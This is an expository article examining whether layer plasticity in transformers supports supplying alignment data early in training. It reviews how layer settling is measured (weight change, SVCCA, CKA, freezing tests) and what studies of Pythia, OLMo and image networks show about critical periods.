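# Layer plasticity in language models and where alignment training makes its changes

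## Layers, training stages and the argument to be tested

Layer plasticity is how readily a layer of a neural network can still change in useful ways as training continues. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their developers intend, because developers usually teach a large language model its values last, after it has acquired most of its knowledge and skills. If most layers have lost plasticity by then, the values might end up in a small part of the network that later training can easily alter. Some researchers want to include alignment data from the start of training. Whether plasticity supports that approach depends on facts about both layers and timing, which researchers have mostly studied in separate experiments.

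### Layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, and the version with 32 billion has 64.

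Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smaller Olmo 3). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

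$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it. (The equations omit a rescaling step called layer normalization.) Applying the rule from the first layer upwards gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added, so no layer has to recompute what earlier layers added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes layers as adding "small computational updates to a persistent state". After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

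The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the attention and MLP parts, which change during training but stay fixed when the model runs. Activations are the numbers that the weights produce for a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces for that input. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. Weight change is the distance between a layer's weights before and after a stage of training, either raw or relative to the layer's size, and researchers can compute it from two checkpoints.

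Training can change a layer's activations without changing its weights because, as the sum above shows, each layer works on what earlier layers have added to the stream. If training alters only layer 5, for example, the activations at layer 20 will generally change as well. A new representation in a late layer is therefore not proof that training changed that layer's weights.

"Early", "middle" and "late" describe a layer's position between input and output, not a time in training. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) fed the output of every layer, in several kinds of model, into 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway up. These results go against the second half of a common view, that early layers pick up low-level cues and the last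 layer holds the most useful summary of the text. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for the model's training objective.

Much of the evidence about layers comes from two tools. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the input, such as sentence length. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and Barez and colleagues count probes as correlational evidence unless someone also intervenes on the activations.

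A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hope that each direction will represent only one concept.

### The stages of training

Every training stage repeats the same loop. The model produces an output, a formula scores it, and an algorithm works out how to change each weight to improve the score. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Every stage updates all the layers unless some are frozen. The stages differ in their data, their scoring and the size of their steps.

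**Pretraining** is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of general text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how writing about AI affects the behavior of models trained on it, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text. A pretrained model continues a text plausibly but has had little training in answering as an assistant.

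**Midtraining** is a stage at the end of pretraining in which the model trains on selected data, usually as the learning rate falls. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens: 25 billion from long documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality collection and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. The stage is usually short, though its boundary with pretraining is a matter of convention. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion midtraining tokens and 8 trillion pretraining tokens for one open model.

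**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** teaches the model to imitate example conversations between a user and an assistant. The model still predicts the next token, but now in replies of the kind the developer wants. In Tice and colleagues' study, this stage used 2.15 million conversations and some of the earlier multiple-choice material, totaling about 4 billion tokens over two passes. That is less than 1% of the tokens in the earlier stages.

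**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** works on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The version Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 maximizes the average, over all pairs, of

$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

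where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected replies, $|y|$ is a reply's length, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from the start of the stage. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the chosen reply should gain probability, compared with the starting model, relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ governs how strongly the formula discourages drift from the starting model. Developers count the data in pairs, and Tice and colleagues used 270,000.

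**Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own replies, then trains it to make the ones that get a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, long a standard method of alignment, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. For Olmo 3, programs check mathematical answers and run code against tests, and another language model scores replies in open-ended chat. The method compares several replies to each prompt, so the developers drop any group in which every reply gets the same reward, because the model can't learn from it. Their training set for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, has roughly 100,000 prompts.

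Post-training includes SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, but the stages used and their order vary. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes, OLMo 2 goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues stop after DPO.

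The size of the steps varies even more than the amount of data. Ettinger and colleagues give these settings for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose Instruct version answers directly while Think writes out its reasoning first:

| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
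| SFT, Instruct | 3.4 billion tokens | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SFT, Think | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO, Instruct | 260,000 pairs | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO, Think | 150,000 pairs | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The peak learning rate for DPO on the Think model is 3,750 times smaller than in pretraining. With so little data and such small steps, DPO can change the weights only slightly in every layer, no matter how plastic the layers are.

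Alignment training is also only part of post-training. In Tice and colleagues' data, 150,000 of the 2.15 million SFT conversations and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs concern safety. Most of the rest trains skills like mathematics, coding and following instructions. Comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training therefore doesn't separate the effects of alignment training from those of the other training.

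### The argument in five premises

Advocates of earlier alignment often speak of depth. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, object to imposing values as a "thin post-processing layer" and expect values to have "deeper roots" if the training text conveys them from the first token. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, who insert short moral reflections into pretraining documents, warn that values introduced after pretraining can be "a thin overlay". These are metaphors, and the "layer" in the first of them is not a layer of a transformer. Research on plasticity suggests a way to take the metaphor literally, which produces the following argument:

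1. Layers lose plasticity at different times in training.
2. By post-training, mainly the late layers still change readily.
3. Alignment training therefore makes a superficial change, mostly in the late layers.
4. A network stores data it receives earlier in training deeper in its structure.
5. Values stored deeper generalize better to new situations and last better through further training.

If all five premises hold, the network's structure gives developers a reason to supply alignment data early in training. In machine learning, "deeper layers" usually means the late layers, which are further from the input, but Premise 4 uses "deeper" for the early and middle layers, whose output the late ones build on. "Superficial", like "shallow", can refer to few output tokens, few parameters, late layers only, or behaviour that further training easily reverses.

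Each premise can fail independently of the others. Premise 1 is about plasticity windows. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) uses this term for the period when a layer must stay trainable for the network to learn what comes next. A plasticity window is a narrower idea than a critical period, which is a stretch of training in which missing or altered data leaves a deficit that later training does not repair. If the windows closed at different times but the late layers' windows did not close last, premise 1 would be true and premise 2 false. A layer might also stop changing through the end of pretraining only because the data no longer required it to change, then change again when SFT introduced a different kind of text.

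Even if the late layers are the most plastic, alignment training does not necessarily change them the most. Plasticity is a layer's capacity to change, and where changes occur also depends on what the model has to learn from the training data. Teaching a model to recognize a harmful request may involve different layers from teaching it to phrase a refusal. Changes confined to the late layers can also have more than superficial effects, since everything the model outputs passes through them.

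Premise 4 does not follow from the first three. Early data updates late layers too, and later training can overwrite its effects in any layer. Early data might also have lasting effects that are unrelated to layer position. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the durability of some skills to early exposure affecting "how capabilities are implemented in the model". This is a weaker claim than saying those skills are stored in earlier layers.

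The last premise combines two properties that can occur separately. A model might keep refusing a certain kind of request through any amount of later fine-tuning and still choose badly in a dilemma unlike anything in its training. Value internalization, in the sense that matters for alignment, requires values both to persist through later training and to guide choices in situations the model wasn't trained on.

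The practical advice could be right even if the argument for it is wrong. Minder and colleagues give a reason for early alignment that doesn't depend on layers. Pretraining covers a far broader range of contexts than post-training, they argue, so it offers more chances to connect values with situations. Experiments on timing typically introduce the same material at different points in training and compare how the finished models behave. They can show that early data works better without locating the change in any layer. Measurements of weight change after ordinary post-training do locate the change, but they can't show what effect the same data would have had earlier in training.

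## How layer plasticity is measured, and which layers settle first in pretraining

The first two premises are that layers lose plasticity at different times and that the late layers keep it longest. Researchers can't read plasticity directly from a checkpoint, so they use indirect measures. They track how far a layer's weights move, how closely its activations resemble their final form, what the network fails to learn once the layer stops training, and how much the network improves when only that layer trains. These measures can rank the same layers differently, and most of the evidence that early layers settle first comes from the comparison of activations alone.

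### Four measures

Weight change is the simplest. Write $W_\ell(t)$ for the matrix of layer $\ell$'s weights after $t$ training steps. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which is the length of the matrix if one treats it as a single long vector. The raw change $d_\ell$ and the relative change $r_\ell$ between steps $s$ and $t$ are

$$d_\ell = \|W_\ell(t)-W_\ell(s)\|_F, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\|W_\ell(s)\|_F}$$

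Suppose layer A's weights have a norm of 10 and move by 0.5, while layer B's have a norm of 40 and move by 1.0. B moved twice as far, but A changed by 5% of its size and B by 2.5%, so which layer appears more plastic depends on whether raw or relative change is reported. Raw change tends to be larger in bigger matrices, and relative change can look large in a layer that started out small.

Weights can also change without affecting what the network computes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, leaves the output unchanged. This is one reason to compare activations instead of weights. A researcher feeds the same inputs to a checkpoint and to the finished model, then scores how similar a layer's activations are in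 the two.

Matching the activations neuron by neuron works badly, because two layers can hold the same information spread differently across their neurons. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this in two steps. They treat each neuron as the list of its responses to all the inputs. First, a singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the layer's activations vary most, and they keep enough of these to explain 99% of the variance, since the remaining directions are mostly noise. Then canonical correlation analysis transforms the two sets of directions linearly so that they line up as well as possible, which gives a correlation $\rho_i$ for each aligned pair. The similarity score is the average,

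$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1,m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the sizes of the two layers.

Kornblith and colleagues found a weakness in scores of this type. Plain canonical correlation ignores every invertible linear transformation, and they proved that any score with this property becomes useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because all representations then score the same. (Discarding directions first, as SVCCA does, makes this less of a problem.) Their alternative, centred kernel alignment or CKA, is now the more common choice:

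$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the two activation matrices, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. In effect, the formula measures whether inputs that lie close together in one representation also lie close together in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly doesn't change the score, but stretching it along only some directions does.

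A CKA score needs a baseline, because even untrained models can score high. In a comparison of 14 language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average score of 0.864 between different models before training and 0.612 after it, so a good part of the similarity came from the architecture. Low scores can also mislead. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to fine-tune, and the first layer of RoBERTa (2019) scored low enough to rank among the most important. This was an artefact of comparing a special token whose starting vector is the same for every input, so that subtracting the mean left only zeros. Whether that layer was fine-tuned changed the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points.

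The third measure intervenes on training. In the freezing test that Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe use in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, the network trains normally until time $t_f$, when the researcher fixes the weights of one layer $\ell$ and lets the others continue. The result is the delay in reaching some skill $v$, compared with an ordinary run:

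$$\Delta t_v(\ell,t_f)=t_v^{\mathrm{freeze}(\ell,t_f)}-t_v^{\mathrm{control}}$$

If freezing a layer long delays a skill or prevents the model from learning it, then learning that skill still depended on changes to that layer. Once freezing the layer makes no difference, its plasticity window for that skill has closed.

The fourth measure reverses the procedure: every layer except one is fixed, and the question is how much the remaining one can achieve. If $L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), $\theta_t$ is the whole set of weights at step $t$, and $\theta_t^{(\ell,k)}$ is the result of $k$ further steps that update only layer $\ell$, the gain is

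$$G_\ell(t,k)=L(\theta_t)-L\big(\theta_t^{(\ell,k)}\big)$$

This comes closest to measuring plasticity as readiness to change usefully, but the result depends on the data used to compute $L$. A layer might gain almost nothing from more web text but a lot from conversations. Freezing a layer tests whether further change in it is necessary, and training it alone tests whether that change is sufficient.

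### A three-layer example

If three layers in a chain each multiply their input by 1.5, an input of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375. Suppose the correct output is 3.6. Training can get there by raising the first multiplier to 1.6 and leaving the other two alone. This changes all three activations, to 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
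| Absolute shift in activation | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Relative shift in activation | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| CKA between old and new, over many inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can the network reach 3.6 with this layer frozen? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can this layer reach 3.6 alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the weights show which layer training changed. The largest absolute shift in activations is in layer 3, whose weight stayed the same. CKA shows no change in any layer because only the scale changed. Both intervention tests give the same result for every layer, since raising any one of the three multipliers to 1.6 would have had the same effect, making each sufficient and none necessary.

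Each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so while the early layers are still changing, the late layers' activations will usually keep changing too, even if the late weights have stopped. Changes in the late layers don't affect the early layers' activations. Comparisons of activations are therefore biased towards finding that early layers settle first.

### Similarity to the final form

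The idea of bottom-up settling comes largely from Raghu and colleagues. They trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a residual network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and compared each layer throughout training with its final state. Layers near the input reached their final form first, though the very top layers were an exception to the bottom-up pattern.

They also turned the observation into a training method called Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer at a point in training that matches its position in the network, so a layer halfway up stops changing halfway through. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. The accuracy result is stronger evidence than the similarity scores that lower layers settle first, because freezing those layers early would have hurt the classifiers if they had still needed important changes.

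A study of translation models soon afterwards looked at the contribution of each layer to the fall in loss. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, used loss change allocation, which multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L(\theta_t)\approx\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta^i}\,\big(\theta^i_{t+1}-\theta^i_t\big)$$

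Adding up the terms for one layer gives its share of the improvement. This resembles the fourth measure, except that all the layers train together. In the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, higher layers contributed more. In the encoder, which reads the original sentence, the first and last layers contributed most. The study presents the higher layers' larger share as support for Raghu and colleagues' finding. But the higher layers generally contributed more at every stage of training, including the beginning. If layers lost their plasticity in order from lowest to highest, the lower layers should contribute first and then stop contributing.

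For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order and released checkpoints from throughout the 143,000 training steps. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) applied CKA to five sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. It compared what each layer's attention and MLP parts add to the residual stream at earlier checkpoints with what they add at the last one. This is a better test than comparing the stream itself, which also carries everything from the layers below, though the additions still depend on the input from those layers.

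At every model size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nearly all the layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training, by which point the average score was about 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention. In the two smallest models, the average was still around 0.5 at that point, and most layers stayed unlike their final state for much of the run. The larger models converged faster on average because more of their late layers settled early. If that trend continues, the late layers of a large model might be noticeably less settled than the early ones for only a short period. Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not test models above 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

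Under a stricter criterion, layers settle much later. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a layer's activations with a dictionary of activation patterns and measures how much of it stays the same between checkpoints. In Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the first two layers reached their final dictionary before the end of training, and they did so in the last third. At the next-to-last checkpoint, similarity still fell with each successive layer. The order is therefore the same as with CKA, but the timing depends on how similar a layer must be to its final state to count as settled. In one analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues count a layer as converging early if it reaches a CKA score of only 0.45 by the first 10% of training.

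Comparing a layer with its final checkpoint also can't show how the layer would respond to new data. The similarity always reaches 1 at the last step, whether the layer had finished changing or the developers simply stopped training.

### Changes in the shape of representations

Researchers can also track properties of a layer's activations, such as how many directions they use, rather than comparing the layer with a later version of itself. Work on moral representations adds another property, how much noise a layer's information can tolerate. Unlike the layer comparisons, these measures show the middle layers changing most and the whole network going through phases.

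Skean and colleagues tracked the layers of Pythia-410M throughout pretraining. The earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. In the middle layers, prompt entropy fell steadily, meaning that the representations of a prompt's tokens spread across fewer directions. Curvature, the average angle by which the path through successive tokens turns, also fell. Skean and colleagues link the early layers' stability to the detokenization hypothesis, which holds that the first layers mainly turn raw tokens into a basic representation and then have little left to learn.

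In Pythia-1B, the layers are fairly similar at first and diverge after about 4,000 steps, less than 3% of the way through training. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into two groups by how they change during training. Layers 4 to 15 settle into low entropy and low curvature, while the others stay higher on both. Over training, the interquartile range across layers more than doubles for entropy, from 0.31 to 0.81, and quadruples for curvature, from 0.015 to 0.060. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), CKA comparisons between layers of the same model also show the layers becoming more distinct as pretraining continues.

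The layers nearest the output did not change the most in either result. If the amount of change indicates plasticity, the most plastic layers during Pythia-410M's pretraining were in the middle, which conflicts with the second premise. But the amount of change is an uncertain guide, because an early layer could learn a simple function quickly and still be able to learn a new one.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found changes that run through the whole depth of the network. They studied Pythia and OLMo 2, the generation of open models before Olmo 3, with a measure called RankMe. Let $p_i$ be the share of the variance in a layer's activations that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. Then

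$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe counts the directions a layer uses, weighted by how much the layer uses each one. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and $k$ if the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions.

The number of directions the representations used fell, rose and fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. During a short warmup phase, as the learning rate ramped up, the representations collapsed onto a few directions and the generated text was repetitive. The number of directions then grew two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase. The models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, most closely towards the end of this phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase that followed, variance became concentrated along the dominant directions, and accuracy kept improving on questions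 that depend on longer context. OLMo 2 7B appeared to go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in pretraining.

Li and colleagues report the same three phases in intermediate layers across the network's depth. This suggests that much of the change in pretraining is a coordinated response to the same data and loss. If layers settled from the bottom up, we would expect the lower ones to finish expanding and compressing when the upper ones had barely begun. The shared pattern also makes it risky to call any layer "settled" in mid-training, because a layer whose dimensionality has levelled off at the peak of its expansion might be about to contract.

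The phases may matter for plasticity in the whole model. Li and colleagues found that models adapted best to supervised fine-tuning when it began around the end of the first compression-seeking phase, well before they were best at answering factual questions. Longer pretraining can therefore improve a model's factual recall while making it adapt less well to fine-tuning. This finding doesn't show which layers are responsible.

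A layer's contribution to the output may stabilize before its activations do. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one layer of Pythia-160M at a time, passing the residual stream through unchanged, and recorded how the model's predictions differed. They repeated this at roughly 10%, 50% and 100% of training in six runs. The ranking of layers by the size of their effect persisted, while the effects themselves kept changing. So a layer's relative influence could be recognizable early in training even while its effect on the predictions was still changing.

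### Freezing layers during training

Saha and colleagues' freezing experiments avoid the problem of inherited changes because they act on a layer's weights. The experiments use a tiny transformer, with four layers and about 2 million parameters, that learns to solve puzzles about stones and potions. Each puzzle has eight stones, and each potion turns one stone into another according to hidden rules. The model sees examples of what most of the potions do and must infer the effect of a pair it hasn't seen.

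The model learned this in stages. It first restricted its answers to the eight stones in the puzzle, around epochs 20 to 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By about epoch 240 it was good at picking the exact stone within the correct half of the puzzle, but it didn't learn which half was correct until about epoch 320. The experimenters froze one layer at a time, at intervals of 10 epochs, and recorded how long the later stages took. They counted a stage as complete once accuracy stayed above 95% for several epochs, and ignored delays of 10 epochs or less.

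Freezing any of the transformer layers soon after the first stage substantially delayed the later stages. Finding the correct half was more sensitive to freezing, and the model sometimes failed to reach that stage within 1,000 epochs. Freezing later caused shorter delays, and freezing late enough caused none. Freezing the token embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, made no noticeable difference to the exact-match stage and little difference to the correct-half stage.

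These are plasticity windows in a causal sense, and they differ by layer. The clearest difference is that the embedding has a shorter window than the four transformer layers above it, although this did not hold in every version of the puzzle. Saha and colleagues describe no consistent order among those four layers. The experiments therefore support the claim that different parts of a network stop being needed for learning at different times, but they do not show that windows close layer by layer from bottom to top.

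A frozen layer can also affect how the others learn. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, studied how a change in one layer affects the others, using five-layer networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Lee copied a network partway through training, pushed the weights of one layer in the copy, and trained the copy and the original under identical conditions, so any later difference in another layer had to come from the push. In networks trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, the push moved the layer by a tenth of its norm over 32 updates.

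Early in training, the other layers responded weakly, with no stable order. Later, the pushed layer's neighbours responded most, followed by layers two and then three steps away. This held in almost all of the 512 networks trained with AdamW, and in more than 90% of another 512 trained with a noisier method. Freezing or retraining a single layer late in training may therefore affect its neighbours more than other layers. Lee's networks have no residual stream. The effect could be weaker in transformers, where the residual stream connects distant layers directly.

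### Late layers that commit early

Two other lines of work find structure that appears early near the output. Bray (2026), in *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, tracked how adjacent layers coordinate in six language models from four families. Early in training, neighbouring layers aligned the dominant directions of their MLP transformations, so they emphasized the same directions in the residual stream. This alignment spread from the output towards the input, the reverse of bottom-up settling. One possible reason is that training works out each layer's correction backwards from the error at the output.

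Whether the alignment lasted depended on the type of MLP. The older kind, with an activation function called GELU, applies one matrix, a nonlinear function $\phi$ and a second matrix. The newer SwiGLU kind multiplies two branches together entry by entry ($\odot$), so that one branch acts as a gate on the other:

$$F_{\mathrm{GELU}}(x)=W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\phi(W_{\mathrm{in}}x), \qquad F_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x)=W_{\mathrm{out}}\big[\psi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big]$$

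Pythia and BLOOM, which use GELU, kept the alignment in their weights, while OLMo 2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU, gradually lost it. These families also differ in data and other design choices, so comparing six models can't establish that SwiGLU's gate is the cause. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) saw a similar but fainter pattern in several kinds of larger network. Slight alignment between neighbouring layers appeared shortly after training began and then became diffuse. There was no clear trend across models in how it varied with depth.

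Most of the evidence on which layers settle first comes from Pythia, whose models use GELU. Given the difference between GELU and SwiGLU, a pattern that holds from the smallest Pythia model to the largest could still be specific to Pythia's design.

In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the translation study) found a case where upper layers settle too early. They trained 20-layer models of about 270 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens and looked at the query and key weights, which determine what each position in the text attends to. In a GPT-style model with GELU, attention in the upper half of the network had become sharply focused by 3% of training, when the lower layers were only just learning to find earlier occurrences of the same token, one of the features that the upper layers would build on.

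Zhu and colleagues then cut the learning rate to a quarter for only the query and key weights in the upper layers, for a short period early in training. This lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three runs. The modified model also matched the ordinary model's final loss with 13% fewer tokens. Halving the learning rate of the entire network made perplexity much worse, at 31.42, so lowering the learning rate in general does not explain the improvement.

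At 3% of training, disabling the upper queries and keys raised perplexity by 82.3 in the ordinary model and by 0.35 in the slowed model. By the end of training the increases were 146.1 and 17.4, so the ordinary model still depended far more on those weights. Temporarily changing one learning rate delayed the sharpening of upper attention from 3% to 20% of training without changing when the lower layers matured, so depth alone did not determine the order in which layers settled in this experiment.

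The problem was much smaller in models with gated MLPs. Replacing GELU with SwiGLU in the same model reduced the benefit of the intervention from 0.59 points of perplexity to 0.11, and a full LLaMA-style design, which many recent open models use, reduced it to 0.02. Because the SwiGLU swap changes only one component, it is better evidence than a comparison of model families that the type of MLP affects when late layers settle.

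### How far "early layers settle first" holds

The claim that early layers settle first holds best when settling is measured by similarity to the final form. Early layers settled first in Raghu and colleagues' image classifiers and in every Pythia model that researchers compared this way. Some of that order would appear even if the weights of every layer slowed down together, because changes in early layers also change the activations of later ones. Freeze Training shows that this effect does not fully explain the order in image classifiers. No equally direct confirmation exists for language models, because the freezing experiments on a small transformer distinguish only between the embedding and the layers above it.

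On other measures the claim is weaker or fails. The earliest layers of Pythia-410M change little after the start of pretraining, but the middle layers change more than the late ones, and the phases of expansion and compression occur throughout the network. Alignment between neighbouring layers starts at the output. An order based on activations can't substitute for measuring weight change or the gain from training one layer alone.

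The first premise is therefore plausible in the modest sense that parts of a network finish at different times. The second premise has much less support. It requires late layers to be better than others at learning something new after pretraining, but these studies mostly track layers as they continue to learn from the same kind of text. Measuring how fine-tuning changes the weights is a more direct test.

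## Critical periods and loss of plasticity

Premise 1, that layers lose plasticity during training, is based on a larger literature about whole networks. People writing about this literature often merge three ideas that have different consequences for alignment. A critical period is a stage of training when missing or altered data does lasting damage. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new data of any kind. Persistence means that traces of what a network learned first survive later training, which can happen even if the network still learns as well as ever.

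If values had a critical period, developers who waited until post-training to teach them might miss it. Loss of plasticity would make late alignment training harder, but would also make the resulting values harder for anyone to train out. If what a network learned early tended to persist, that would favour using alignment data early, even if the network never became less able to learn.

| Idea | An experiment that would show it | An experiment that would not |
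|---|---|---|
| Critical period | Corrupt the data for a limited time, restore it, and give the network as much clean training as a control. It never catches up, and the same corruption later does less harm. | Test the network as soon as the corruption ends and find that it does badly. |
| Loss of plasticity | Train copies of an early and a late checkpoint on the same new data for the same number of steps. The late copy learns less. | Find that a network forgets old data while it learns new data. |
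| Persistence | Teach A, then B until A seems lost. The network relearns A faster than one that never saw it. | Find that a network that learned A first ends up worse at B. |

### A temporary deficit in image networks

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract in an image classifier. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset that Raghu and colleagues also used. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they shrank every image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again to blur the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs, the same number a control network received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with the control. In the worst cases, its final error was about three times the control's.

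To find when the network was most vulnerable, they limited the blur to 40 epochs and varied its starting point. The damage peaked around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

The type of deficit also mattered. Networks that first trained on upside-down images, or with the labels shuffled, recovered fully. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about them. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist.

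They link the timing to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights $w$ would alter the network's predictions. They track its trace,

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\left[\|\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\|^2\right]$$

where $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$ for image $x$. This quantity rose steeply early in training and fell once accuracy began to level off, and sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. On their account, the network first builds strong connections suited to the data it sees, then prunes the redundant ones, after which it can no longer reorganize. The evidence for this is the match between the two curves, since they did not manipulate Fisher information directly.

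The effect occurs in several architectures. Achille and colleagues also found it in residual and fully connected networks, and *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto) reports it in networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix.

The learning rate partly determines how permanent the damage is. In the original experiments, the rate fell by 3% every epoch, so by epoch 60 it was 16% of its starting value, and a network could unlearn the blur only in small steps. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the blur experiment but reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images arrived, which removed most of the deficit. In a related experiment, where the network first trained on only 1,000 clean images, the reset removed the deficit completely.

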